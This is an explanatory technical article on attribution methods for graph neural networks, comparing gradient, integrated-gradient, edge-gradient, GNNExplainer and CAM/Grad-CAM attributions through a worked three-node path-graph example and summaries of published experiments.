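# Gradient and decomposition attributions for graph neural networks: stability, unimportant parameters and structural priors

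## Graph neural networks and what an attribution measures

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph consists of nodes, which may represent atoms, people or scientific papers, and edges, which join pairs of nodes and may represent chemical bonds, friendships or citations. Researchers train GNNs to predict, for example, whether a molecule is toxic or which field a paper belongs to. An attribution method gives each node, edge or feature of the input graph a number for how much it contributed to one such prediction.

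In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) give two main reasons for computing attributions. A well-trained network may have learned something about molecules or social groups that its users do not yet know, and users need to check that it uses the graph as intended rather than reaching right answers through a wrong cue. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, reserves the word "attribution" for splitting a single prediction into contributions from separate features, and counts examples, rules and counterfactuals as other kinds of explanation. Even in this narrow sense, the word covers several measurements, which can rank the nodes of the same small graph differently.

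### Message passing

Each node has a list of numbers, its features. For a paper in a citation network, the list might record which words occur in the text. The lists of all n nodes, stacked as rows, form a matrix H. The n × n adjacency matrix A records the edges, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else.

A GNN updates the node vectors layer by layer. In one layer every node collects the vectors of its neighbours, adds them up and turns the sum into a new vector of its own. This is message passing, and *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) fitted at least eight earlier models into the scheme. The simplest layer of this kind is

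H' = ReLU(A H W)

In the product A H, each node's row is the sum of its neighbours' rows in H. W is a matrix of learned weights that mixes the features in the same way for every node. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A node is not its own neighbour, so the sum would leave out its own vector. Most designs therefore add a self-loop, an edge from each node to itself, by writing 1s on the diagonal of A.

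Two common refinements are normalisation and a bias. The graph convolutional network (GCN) in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) divides each entry of A by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges, including the self-loop. Without normalisation, a node with hundreds of neighbours would end up with far larger values than a node with two. A simpler variant divides the sum by the receiving node's degree, which makes it an average. The bias is a learned constant that the layer adds before the ReLU. It complicates attribution because part of the output then comes from no input.

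### The score

After the last layer, the network has one vector per node. In node prediction, it computes its output from a single node's vector. Kipf and Welling trained a two-layer GCN this way on Cora, a network of 2,708 papers in seven classes, with only 20 labelled papers per class. In graph prediction, a readout merges all the node vectors into one by taking their sum, average or maximum, and one or two more layers use the result to predict a property of the whole graph, such as the solubility of a molecule.

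A classifier produces one number per class. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by their total to give probabilities. An attribution explains a single number, called the score, which is usually the class's value before softmax. The class's probability would be an awkward choice because it can rise when only another class's value has fallen.

### A path graph with three nodes

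A graph of three nodes in a row, A–B–C, illustrates most of what follows. (Here A names a node, not the matrix.) Each node has a self-loop and a single feature, with the value 1 at A, 0 at B and 2 at C. The network has two layers, every weight equals 1, aggregation is a plain sum, and there is no bias or normalisation. The rows of the adjacency matrix are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the score is the second-layer value of node B.

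In the first layer, A adds its own feature to B's and gets 1 + 0 = 1. B adds all three features and gets 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. C gets 0 + 2 = 2. None of these is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing. In the second layer, B adds the new values of A, B and C, and the score is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6.

Because B has an edge to every node, itself included, the second layer at B adds up all the first-layer values. A one-layer network with a sum readout over the whole graph would therefore give the same 6, so the example applies to a graph prediction as well as a node prediction. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves its results about GNN attributions for networks that also use sum aggregation without biases, but it allows the layers to have any weights.

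### Why influence arrives along many walks

Each further layer carries information one more edge, so after K layers a node's vector depends on everything up to K steps away, as *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (2021) explains. It usually depends on a distant node through more than one route. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) defines a walk as an ordered sequence of nodes, one for each layer, starting at the input and ending at the output. In the path graph, A's feature reaches the score by two walks. It can stay at A in the first layer and move to B in the second (A→A→B), or move to B in the first and stay there in the second (A→B→B). C's feature likewise has two walks. B's own feature has three, since it can go to A and back, go to C and back, or stay at B.

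With all weights equal to 1, each walk adds the feature of its starting node to the score once. For features a, b and c, the score is therefore 2a + 3b + 2c, which gives 2 + 0 + 4 = 6. Seven walks are easy to list, but a third layer would raise the number to 17 and a fourth to 41. This exponential growth is the main computational burden of methods that score every walk separately.

How far a node's influence spreads thus depends on the shape of the graph as well as on the weights. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) measures the influence of one node on another by how much a change in the first node's input features changes the second node's final vector. For a GCN that averages over neighbours, the paper proves that, in expectation, a node's influence distribution equals the distribution of a random walk with as many steps as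 the network has layers. The proof assumes that every path through the network has the same chance of passing its ReLUs. Real networks meet this assumption only roughly, although the influence maps of the paper's trained networks looked close to the prediction. In the path graph every ReLU lets its value through, so the match is exact. A two-step random walk from B ends at A with probability 5/18, at B with 8/18 and at C with 5/18. If the example averaged instead of summing, these probabilities would be the weights on the three features, and the score would be 5/6.

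The graph is present in every layer of the network, as Schnake and colleagues point out, but a score for each node's input features may reflect only what the node does in the first layer. This problem has no counterpart in images. For example, node B's feature is 0, so it adds nothing of its own to the sum. But B also relays information from other nodes, so cutting its self-loop removes the walks A→B→B and C→B→B and lowers the score from 6 to 3.

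Edges raise a related difficulty. In one of the earliest studies of the subject, *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) observed that an edge without features of its own receives no attribution from a backward pass to the input features, even when the edge's presence decides the prediction. One remedy is to treat the entries of the adjacency matrix as inputs too.

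### Three questions about one score

The question of how much node C mattered to the score of 6 can mean three things: how strongly the score would react to a tiny change in C's feature, how much of the 6 that feature supplies, or what the score would be without it. These are the questions of reaction, contribution and removal. The answers for the path graph are as follows.

| Node | Feature | Reaction (change in score per unit of feature) | Contribution to the score of 6 | Fall in score when the feature becomes 0 |
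|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

B ranks first by reaction and last by the other two measures. Both rankings are valid, because adding a unit at B would raise the score more than adding one anywhere else, and B currently has no units.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial written mostly with images in mind, makes the same distinction. The gradient of a car detector shows what would make the picture "more/less a car", while the user more often wants to know what makes it a car. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an investment example. Suppose that capital in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. A spare dollar should go into the second, but if the investor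 has placed $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000.

A trained GNN can show the same split. Baldassarre and Azizpour built graphs of people who are sick or healthy, some of them immune, where a sick person infects every neighbour who is not immune unless the link between them is virtual. They then examined why the network predicted that one healthy person, node 2, would fall ill. Sensitivity analysis, which squares the gradient, put much of the weight on node 2 itself, because if node 2 had been sicker at the start, it would have been sicker at the end. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the inputs, gave positive shares to node 1 being sick and to the link from node 1 being real, and a negative share to node 2 being healthy. Baldassarre and Azizpour found the LRP result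 closer to how a person would describe the infection. That judgement is fair if the person wants to know what contributed to the prediction, but the sensitivity result was also correct as a measure of how the prediction reacts to changes in the input.

Contribution and removal agree in the path graph because its score is a weighted sum of the features. Ancona and colleagues proved that all the methods they compared, including one that sets features to zero one at a time, give identical answers when the model is linear. In nonlinear models, contribution and removal can disagree, because removing inputs one at a time can miss inputs that matter together. Suppose a person has two sick neighbours and the network aggregates by the maximum, so that only the largest message counts. Removing either neighbour leaves the score unchanged because the other still sends the same message. Removal therefore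 assigns zero to each neighbour, even though the two are the only source of the infection. Ancona and colleagues saw a milder form of this with images of handwritten digits. Deleting pixels in the order given by single removals changed the score fastest at first, but after about 20 pixels, the order from a method that averages the gradient between a blank image and the real one did better.

The case of the two neighbours also shows that contribution is the least well defined of the three quantities. Once the change is specified, running the network again gives a definite answer for reaction and removal. Contribution in a nonlinear network depends on a chosen rule for dividing the score, and two reasonable rules may give one neighbour all of it or each neighbour half. Much of the disagreement among attribution methods is about this rule.

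On a graph, removal can mean blanking a node's features, cutting an edge or deleting the node. For A in the path graph, each of these lowers the score by 2. For B, blanking the feature leaves the score unchanged, while deleting the node removes the place where the score is read. In chemistry, deleting an atom produces a different molecule or no valid molecule, and the training data may contain nothing like it. Cutting a friendship out of the data shows how the network's output changes, but not what would happen if the friendship ended. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that attributions amount to causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which users rarely state and the data satisfy even more rarely.

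### Families of methods

The usual grouping of methods comes from the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020), which sorts explanations of single predictions into four branches. The first branch combines gradient and hidden-feature methods, which are better kept apart. Gradient attributions measure the importance of each input by the derivative of the score with respect to that input. Hidden-feature attributions map the node vectors of a late layer back onto the nodes of the input graph. Decomposition methods, the second branch, divide the score among the neurons of the last hidden layer and pass the shares backwards, layer by layer, until the whole score is distributed over the inputs. The other two branches are perturbation methods, which change the input and measure the effect on the prediction, and surrogate methods, which fit a simpler model to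 the network's behaviour on similar inputs.

*TACENR* (2026), a paper on explaining node vectors, still uses this grouping, but the classification of some methods has changed. The 2020 survey lists class activation mapping (CAM), which weights the final node vectors by the classifier's weights, as a gradient method. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, and He and colleagues list it as a decomposition method. The 2023 survey keeps the related method Grad-CAM, which replaces the classifier's weights with gradients, among the gradient methods.

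## Gradient attributions: how the score reacts to small changes

The gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ is the change in the score S per unit of a very small change in the feature xᵢ. In the path graph it is 2 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so B ranks first even though its feature is 0. Researchers have proposed many variations on the gradient. Most were first developed to fix problems in saliency maps for image classifiers, and not all of them suit graphs.

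### The gradient and its square

A single backward pass yields the gradient for every feature. The pass starts with the value 1 at the score, multiplies it by each weight along the way, and adds up the signals that meet at the same neuron. At a ReLU, the signal passes unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero otherwise. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early work on gradient maps for images, uses this rule. In the path graph, B's second-layer value is the sum of all three first-layer values, so each of those receives a 1. A's feature went into two of them, so its gradient is 2, and B's went into all three, so its gradient is 3. The gradient here is the number of walks from a node to the output.

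Xie and Lu (2019) applied gradient attribution to GCNs in *Interpreting and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method*. They warned against following only the path from the explained node's features through its own first-layer vector to its output, because this omits what the neighbours contribute and what the node sends to a neighbour and gets back. Their method lists all the active paths and adds up the derivatives along them. A backward pass to the whole feature matrix gives the same sum without listing any paths.

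Most nodes have many features, and their derivatives may cancel if one simply adds them. Sensitivity analysis avoids this by squaring them first. For a node v with features numbered k,

sensitivity of v = Σₖ (∂S/∂xᵥₖ)²

For the path graph, squaring gives 4, 9 and 4, which raises B's share of the total from 43% to 53%. Squaring also discards the sign, so a feature that would raise the score looks the same as one that would lower it.

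### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to see which part of an image activates a given neuron. The existing tool, the deconvolutional network, relied on pooling layers, which their network did not have, and without them it gave no recognisable picture for the higher layers. Their guided backpropagation changes only what happens at a ReLU. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives the three rules in a common notation. With z for the ReLU's input on the forward pass and g for the signal that reaches it on the way back, they are:

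| Method | Signal passed on |
|---|---|
| Gradient | g if z > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | g if g > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | g if z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0 |

The extra condition stops signals from neurons that reduce the activation under study. This makes the pictures sharper, but the result is no longer a derivative, as Springenberg and colleagues point out. It can also have the wrong sign. For example, if S = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₂) with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the score is 4 − 2 = 2 and the gradient for x₂ is 1 − 2 = −1. Guided backpropagation drops the −2 at the second ReLU and gives x₂ a value of +1, although raising x₂ lowers the score.

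All weights in the path graph are positive, so the method returns the plain gradient. On Baldassarre and Azizpour's infection graphs, it correctly identified the sick neighbour as the source but gave very little importance to the link between the two people.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying the derivative by the feature's value turns a measure of reaction into a measure of contribution:

contribution of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

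For the path graph, this product gives the contributions found earlier, which were 2, 0 and 4. It too was originally meant to produce a sharper picture. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) credits the product with using the sign and strength of the input, and describes it as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the input went to zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that in piecewise linear networks the product equals the result of LRP-0, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, if the rule includes the biases.

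The product of gradient and input is zero wherever the input is zero, even if the score is sensitive to that input. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the ball's pixels get no attribution. Chemistry networks often code an atom's type as a row of zeros with a single 1, so a network may rely on an atom not being oxygen, yet the oxygen entry gets no attribution.

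### Saturation

A person with two neighbours catches an infection if at least one of them is sick. Suppose a network computes this as

S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

where each feature is 1 for a sick neighbour and 0 for a healthy one. With both neighbours sick, the ReLU receives 1 − 2 = −1 and outputs 0, so the score is 1. A slight change in either feature leaves the score at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so are the squared gradient, guided backpropagation and gradient times input. Healing only one neighbour changes nothing either, as in the earlier example with the maximum.

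This is saturation, where a feature has already had its full effect and small changes around the present input no longer change the score. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this form to show that both gradients and removing features one at a time fail under saturation. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists saturation as a weakness of sensitivity analysis and guided backpropagation on graphs.

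A classifier's last step can cause a weaker form of the problem. If a sigmoid turned the path graph's score of 6 into a probability of 0.9975, the gradients would shrink from 2, 3 and 2 to about 0.005, 0.007 and 0.005. All three shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same, but differences between graphs would mostly reflect how confident the network was. This is another reason to explain the value before the final softmax, as Xie and Lu do.

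### SmoothGrad: averaging near the input

Raw gradient maps of images look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply over distances too small to matter. They moved from one image to another that looked identical to a person, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably along the way while the classification stayed correct. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

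SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) Σ ∂S(x + noise)/∂xᵢ

The noise is Gaussian, and Smilkov and colleagues recommend a standard deviation σ of 10% to 20% of the range of the input values. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images, because nobody knew the correct map for any of them.

SmoothGrad does little to correct saturation. In the infection example, the gradient stays at zero unless the noise lowers x₁ + x₂ from 2 to below 1. With σ = 0.2, this happens in about one copy in 5,000, so the average gradient is about 0.0002. The method can also add noise to the map. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that some of SmoothGrad's copies fall outside the range of valid inputs and contribute noise, up to 12.6% in its experiment. When a graph's features can only be 0 or 1, almost every noisy copy is an invalid input.

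### Integrated gradients: averaging along a line

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, attacked saturation directly. Their starting point was a requirement they call sensitivity: if two inputs differ in a single feature and the network gives them different scores, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients fail it wherever the score has gone flat. Integrated gradients compare the input x with a second input x′, the baseline, which stands for the absence of information. The method averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

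IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the infection example with a baseline of two healthy neighbours, both features equal α at point α. The gradient is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that, so its average is 1/2 and each neighbour receives half of the score.

The attributions always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. They also depend only on the function the network computes, so two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral, so the method takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a single gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the attributions still add up to a value close to S(x) − S(x′).

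One of their own tests used networks that screen molecules for activity against a protein, with all atom and atom-pair features set to zero as the baseline. For one active molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%. In another network, several atoms of the same molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. This exposed a flaw in the architecture, which had not fully mixed atom and pair features. As a result, any two atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each kind contributed equally.

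### What is an empty graph?

The choice of baseline can change the attributions substantially. In the path graph, a baseline with all features at 0 gives attributions of 2 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C. With all features at 1, the baseline's score is 7, and the attributions become 0, −3 and 2. They add up to −1, which is the graph's score of 6 minus the baseline's score of 7. B now has the largest attribution in magnitude because its feature of 0 differs from the baseline's 1.

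Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that contains no signal and scores near zero. A black image meets both conditions and is also a possible photograph. For text they use a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no word, arguing that training shrinks the vectors of unimportant words towards zero. That argument fails for atoms whose codes a chemist fixed by hand, since training does not change those codes. A row of zeros then represents no element, and the line towards it passes through molecules with fractional atoms. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes more generally that the method assumes continuous data in which a straight line is the shortest path between two points.

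Setting the features to zero also leaves the edges in place. Without biases this does no harm, because the score of an all-zero input is then exactly zero, as Ancona and colleagues note. They add that the score is often near zero even with biases, and call the choice of zero reasonable but arbitrary. With biases, however, the score of an all-zero input can depend on the graph's edges. If the first layer of the path network has a bias of 1 and every feature is zero, each first-layer value is 1. The score is then 3 at B and 2 at A, so it still depends on how many neighbours a node has. With the real features the score at B is 9, of which integrated gradients distribute only 9 − 3 = 6 among the nodes. The other 3 come from the biases and the edges together and are not assigned to any node.

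A baseline can also remove the edges, but *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) warns that removing all messages changes the graph's degree statistics, which may give a trained network inputs unlike those it was trained on. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attributions on molecules, sets all node and edge features to zero, on the grounds that all 14 of its networks then predict that no pattern is present. Users of other networks can make the same check, but their networks may not pass it.

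### Where integrated gradients and gradient times input agree

For a ReLU network without biases, all this averaging turns out to be unnecessary if the baseline is zero. Multiply every input feature by a positive number α. The sums entering the first layer's ReLUs also grow by the factor α, and since none of them changes sign, the same ReLUs stay open. The same happens in every later layer, so

S(αx) = α S(x)

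Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ and dividing by α shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, so its average along that line is the gradient at x, and IGᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove a more general version of this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. If the score grows with the k-th power of α, integrated gradients equal gradient times input divided by k. They recommend building networks without biases so that one backward pass replaces up to 300, and they found the loss of accuracy surprisingly small in the two fields they tried. The argument also holds for GNNs whose layers take sums, averages or maxima over neighbours, because the edges stay the same while the features shrink. It fails for layers that compute edge weights from the features, such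 as attention layers.

A bias can make gradient times input and integrated gradients give very different attributions. For S = ReLU(x − 10) and x = 12, the score is 2. Gradient times input attributes 12 to x, which leaves −10 for the bias. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 attribute 2 to x, because the gradient is 0 until x reaches 10 and 1 from there to 12.

Without biases, the attributions add up to the score, so the gradients cannot all be zero when the score is nonzero. But a single important feature can still receive zero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients from zero assign everything to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole path. A method that averages over the orders in which the features could be added gives each of them 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either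 answer somewhat subjective.

### Edges as inputs

When edges have no features, we can attribute the score to them by multiplying each message by a weight ω, equal to 1 for every edge in the graph, and differentiating the score with respect to ω. He and colleagues distinguish two versions of this edge gradient. The input-level version gives each edge one weight for all layers, while the layerwise version gives it a separate weight in each layer. The results below are for the path graph, with each edge split into its two directions.

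| Edge | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | One weight for both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A→B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B→A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B→B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B→C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C→B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C→C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Gradient times input missed B's role as a relay, which now appears as the 3 on its self-loop. The last column adds up to twice the score because every walk crosses two edges and is counted once for each. Hesse and colleagues' factor k corrects this. Multiplying all the edge weights by α multiplies each two-step walk's contribution by α², so k is 2, and integrated gradients from a graph without edges are half the values in the last column.

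Dividing by the number of steps understates the longer routes in networks that also have shorter routes to the output. Halfway to the baseline, a message that crosses three edges arrives with an eighth of its strength, while a message that crosses one edge arrives with half. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* concludes that integrated gradients on edges systematically underestimate information that travels far.

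### Edge gradients, occlusion and learned masks

Occlusion measures an edge's importance by deleting it and recording how far the model's score falls. He et al. prove that for a linear GNN, one with sum aggregation and no ReLUs or biases, occlusion gives the same result as the layerwise edge gradient. Every walk crosses exactly one edge in each layer, so the score is a weighted sum of that layer's edge weights. The gradient for an edge therefore equals the drop in the score when its weight goes from 1 to 0. Deleting several edges in one layer lowers the score by the sum of their gradients.

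The equality can fail when an edge has one weight shared by all layers. Setting B's feature to 1 raises the path graph's score to 9. The walk B→B→B now carries a message and crosses the self-loop twice. The gradient therefore counts this walk twice, so the self-loop's gradient is 5, but deleting the loop lowers the score by only 4.

ReLUs also break the equality, because deleting one edge may change whether a neuron is active for messages from other edges. He and colleagues recover an average version by assuming that each ReLU is active independently and with the same probability, which no trained network satisfies exactly. They compared layerwise gradients with layerwise occlusion in a four-layer ReLU network that predicts the number of steps from a node to the nearest infected node, on random graphs of 1,000 nodes. The two were very similar in all four layers.

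Their second result concerns GNNExplainer, an early and influential explanation method for GNNs. It uses gradient descent to learn a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each edge. Training favors masks under which the network still makes its original prediction, and penalizes large masks and undecided values. He and colleagues show that for a single linear layer and two classes, the best mask without these penalties keeps exactly the edges with a positive gradient. For deeper networks, they vary one edge at a time. The best mask value for that edge is 1 if the derivative is positive at every weight between 0 and 1, and 0 if it is negative throughout, regardless of its size.

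He and colleagues checked this on graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 blue and the rest grey. They trained a one-layer linear network to classify nodes by whether they have more red or more blue neighbours. They then compared GNNExplainer's mask with a simpler one that has a 1 for each edge with a positive gradient and a 0 for all others. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for masks that are proportional to each other, was 0.998. Both masks assign 0 to a blue neighbour, which counts against "more red", and to a grey one, which has no effect. Training a second mask for the opposite class and subtracting it from the first restored this distinction, and the result had a similarity of 0.974 to the raw gradients.

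On the infection task, the cosine similarity between the GNNExplainer mask and the positive-gradient mask was 0.85. This is weaker evidence that the two agree than it looks, because random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.61 with a mask that keeps half of the edges and 0.87 with one that keeps them all.

He and colleagues then trained three common architectures with one to five layers on eight real datasets, and measured how often an edge's gradient changes sign as its weight goes from 1 to 0. In node classification, the gradient changed sign for only a small percentage of edges, which supports the explanation by signs. In graph classification, it changed sign for almost all of them, so the proof's condition fails there. They attribute the remaining resemblance to GNNExplainer's penalties, which favour small masks with values near 0 or 1.

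## Hidden-feature attributions: reading importance from the last layer

Gradient attributions trace the score back to the input features or the edges, while hidden-feature attributions stop at the node vectors of the last layer. Hidden-feature attributions therefore need little computation, and for some networks they split the score exactly. However, a node's final vector also holds information from its neighbours, so it can be important even when the node's own features are not.

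### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping (CAM) began as a method for image classifiers and requires a network that ends in a particular way. After the last message-passing layer, the network must pool the node vectors by sum or average, and a linear classifier must turn the pooled vector into the score. Let hₙₖ be entry k of node n's final vector, and wₖ the classifier's weight on that entry for the class in question. With sum pooling and no bias,

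S = Σₖ wₖ (Σₙ hₙₖ) = Σₙ (Σₖ wₖ hₙₖ)

The two sides add up the same products in a different order. The bracket on the right belongs to a single node, and CAM takes it as that node's attribution:

CAM of node n = Σₖ wₖ hₙₖ

Average pooling divides every term by the number of nodes, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The attributions leave out the classifier's bias, if it has one. Apart from this bias, they add up exactly to the score, and setting one node's final vector to zero lowers the score by that node's attribution.

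The one-layer version of the path graph, with a sum readout, meets these conditions. The final values of nodes A, B and C are 1, 3 and 2. Because the classifier's weight is 1, these are also their CAM scores. B receives half of the total score although its own input feature is 0. The table below shows where each final value comes from.

| | From A's feature | From B's feature | From C's feature | Total (CAM) |
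|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's final value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B's final value | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| C's final value | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total (gradient times input) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

CAM sums the rows and gradient times input sums the columns, so both divide the same score of 6. B's CAM value of 3 correctly gives B's share of the score just before pooling, but it does not show which features supplied that share. Yuan and colleagues therefore call it a heuristic assumption that final node vectors reflect the importance of the input nodes.

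### How more layers increase the mixing

Each layer extends a node's reach by one step, so the mixing grows with depth. According to *GOAt* (2024), a typical GNN has two to six message-passing layers. With three layers, the final vector of an atom in the middle of a long chain combines information from seven atoms.

Adding layers to the path graph shows the effect on CAM. All weights stay at 1, and the readout still sums over the nodes.

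| Layers | Final values of A, B, C | CAM shares of A, B, C | Shares supplied by the features of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 17%, 50%, 33% | 33%, 0%, 67% |
| 2 | 4, 6, 5 | 27%, 40%, 33% | 33%, 0%, 67% |
| 3 | 10, 15, 11 | 28%, 42%, 31% | 33%, 0%, 67% |
| Many | | 29%, 41%, 29% | 33%, 0%, 67% |

C's feature always supplies twice as much as A's, but with more layers CAM gives the two nodes nearly equal shares. As the number of layers grows, the CAM shares approach limits that depend only on the shape of the graph, so swapping the features of A and C would not change these limits. If the layers averaged instead of summing, each node's share would approach one third. Trained networks may not mix features this strongly, because their weights can keep a node's own information separate from its neighbours'. CAM does not show whether a particular network does this.

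### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM replaces the classifier's weights with gradients. For each entry k, it averages the derivative of the score over all N nodes:

αₖ = (1/N) Σₙ ∂S/∂hₙₖ

Grad-CAM of node n = Σₖ αₖ hₙₖ

Grad-CAM only requires that the derivatives exist, so the network may have any number of layers between the pooling and the score. If the network ends with the layers that CAM requires, the two methods agree. With sum pooling, the derivative for entry k is wₖ at every node, so the average is also wₖ. With average pooling, both are wₖ/N, which only rescales the result. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) gives this proof for image networks.

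The methods can differ when the derivative varies from node to node. Suppose the path graph's readout takes the maximum of the final values instead of their sum. The score is then 3 and comes entirely from B, so the derivatives are 0, 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 1/3 and assigns 1/3 to A, 1 to B and 2/3 to C. A and C get attributions although neither value contributed to the score, and the attributions sum to 2 instead of the score of 3.

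Draelos and Carin found the same flaw in image classifiers. When a network classified chest scans for two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. Their alternative, HiResCAM, highlighted the lungs in the same scans. It multiplies each derivative by its own hidden value before summing. This is gradient times input at a hidden layer, and it correctly gives 0, 3 and 0 in the example with the maximum. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact, apart from the bias, for networks with a single linear layer after the last convolution.

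With sum or average pooling, averaging the last layer's gradients over the nodes changes nothing, because every node has the same gradient. But if nonlinear layers follow the pooling, the attributions can still fail to add up to the score. If the path graph's score were ReLU(sum − 4), it would be 6 − 4 = 2. The derivative would be 1 at every node, so Grad-CAM would again give 1, 3 and 2, which add up to 6. This problem can arise in many GNNs, since *GOAt* describes several fully connected layers after message passing as the usual design.

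### Why both methods need a graph-level task

In node prediction, the score depends only on one node's final vector. CAM would assign the whole score to that node and reveal nothing about the rest of the graph. Grad-CAM does worse because it also gives attributions to nodes whose final vectors the score does not use. In the two-layer path graph, the final values of A, B and C are 4, 6 and 5, and the score is B's value. The derivative is 1 at B and 0 elsewhere, so the average is 1/3 and the attributions are 1.33, 2 and 1.67. A and C together receive more than half of the total. In a larger graph, even a node with no connection to B could receive an attribution.

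Yuan and colleagues therefore limit both methods to graph classification. Kakkad and colleagues list Grad-CAM under node classification, but the task in the three datasets they name for it is to classify whole molecules.

### The first experiments on graphs

Pope, Kolouri and colleagues adapted CAM and Grad-CAM to graphs in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They trained GCNs with three layers, average pooling and a softmax classifier, so the two methods gave the same result. On three molecular datasets, the networks predicted whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier (BBBP, about 2,000 molecules), blocks the enzyme β-secretase (BACE, about 1,500) or activates the estrogen receptor (one task from TOX21, about 6,200). In two other tasks, the networks used graphs of the objects in photographs to classify the scenes as country or urban, and as indoor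 or outdoor.

For each graph, Pope and colleagues computed one map per class, set negative values to zero and rescaled the two maps together. They then used three measures:

- **Fidelity** is the fall in accuracy after blanking every node with a value above 0.01.
- **Contrastivity** is the percentage of highlighted nodes that appear in the map of only one class.
- **Sparsity** is the percentage of nodes that appear in neither map.

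The results for molecules include a contrastive form of excitation backpropagation, a decomposition method that passes shares of the score back through positive weights. Each cell gives the values for BBBP, BACE and TOX21.

| Method | Fidelity | Contrastivity (%) | Sparsity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, positive part | 0.19, 0.38, 0.53 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 |
| CAM and Grad-CAM | 0.17, 0.36, 0.11 | 100, 100, 100 | 6, 9, 5 |
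| Grad-CAM averaged over layers | 0.17, 0.38, 0.17 | 41, 29, 44 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.18, 0.35, 0.12 | 97, 97, 97 | 41, 53, 31 |

Pope and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was the most suitable of these methods for graphs of moderate size, mainly because of its contrastivity. They also said it had the second-highest fidelity, which was true on the indoor-outdoor task. On all three molecule datasets, however, its fidelity was the lowest or second-lowest of the methods they tested.

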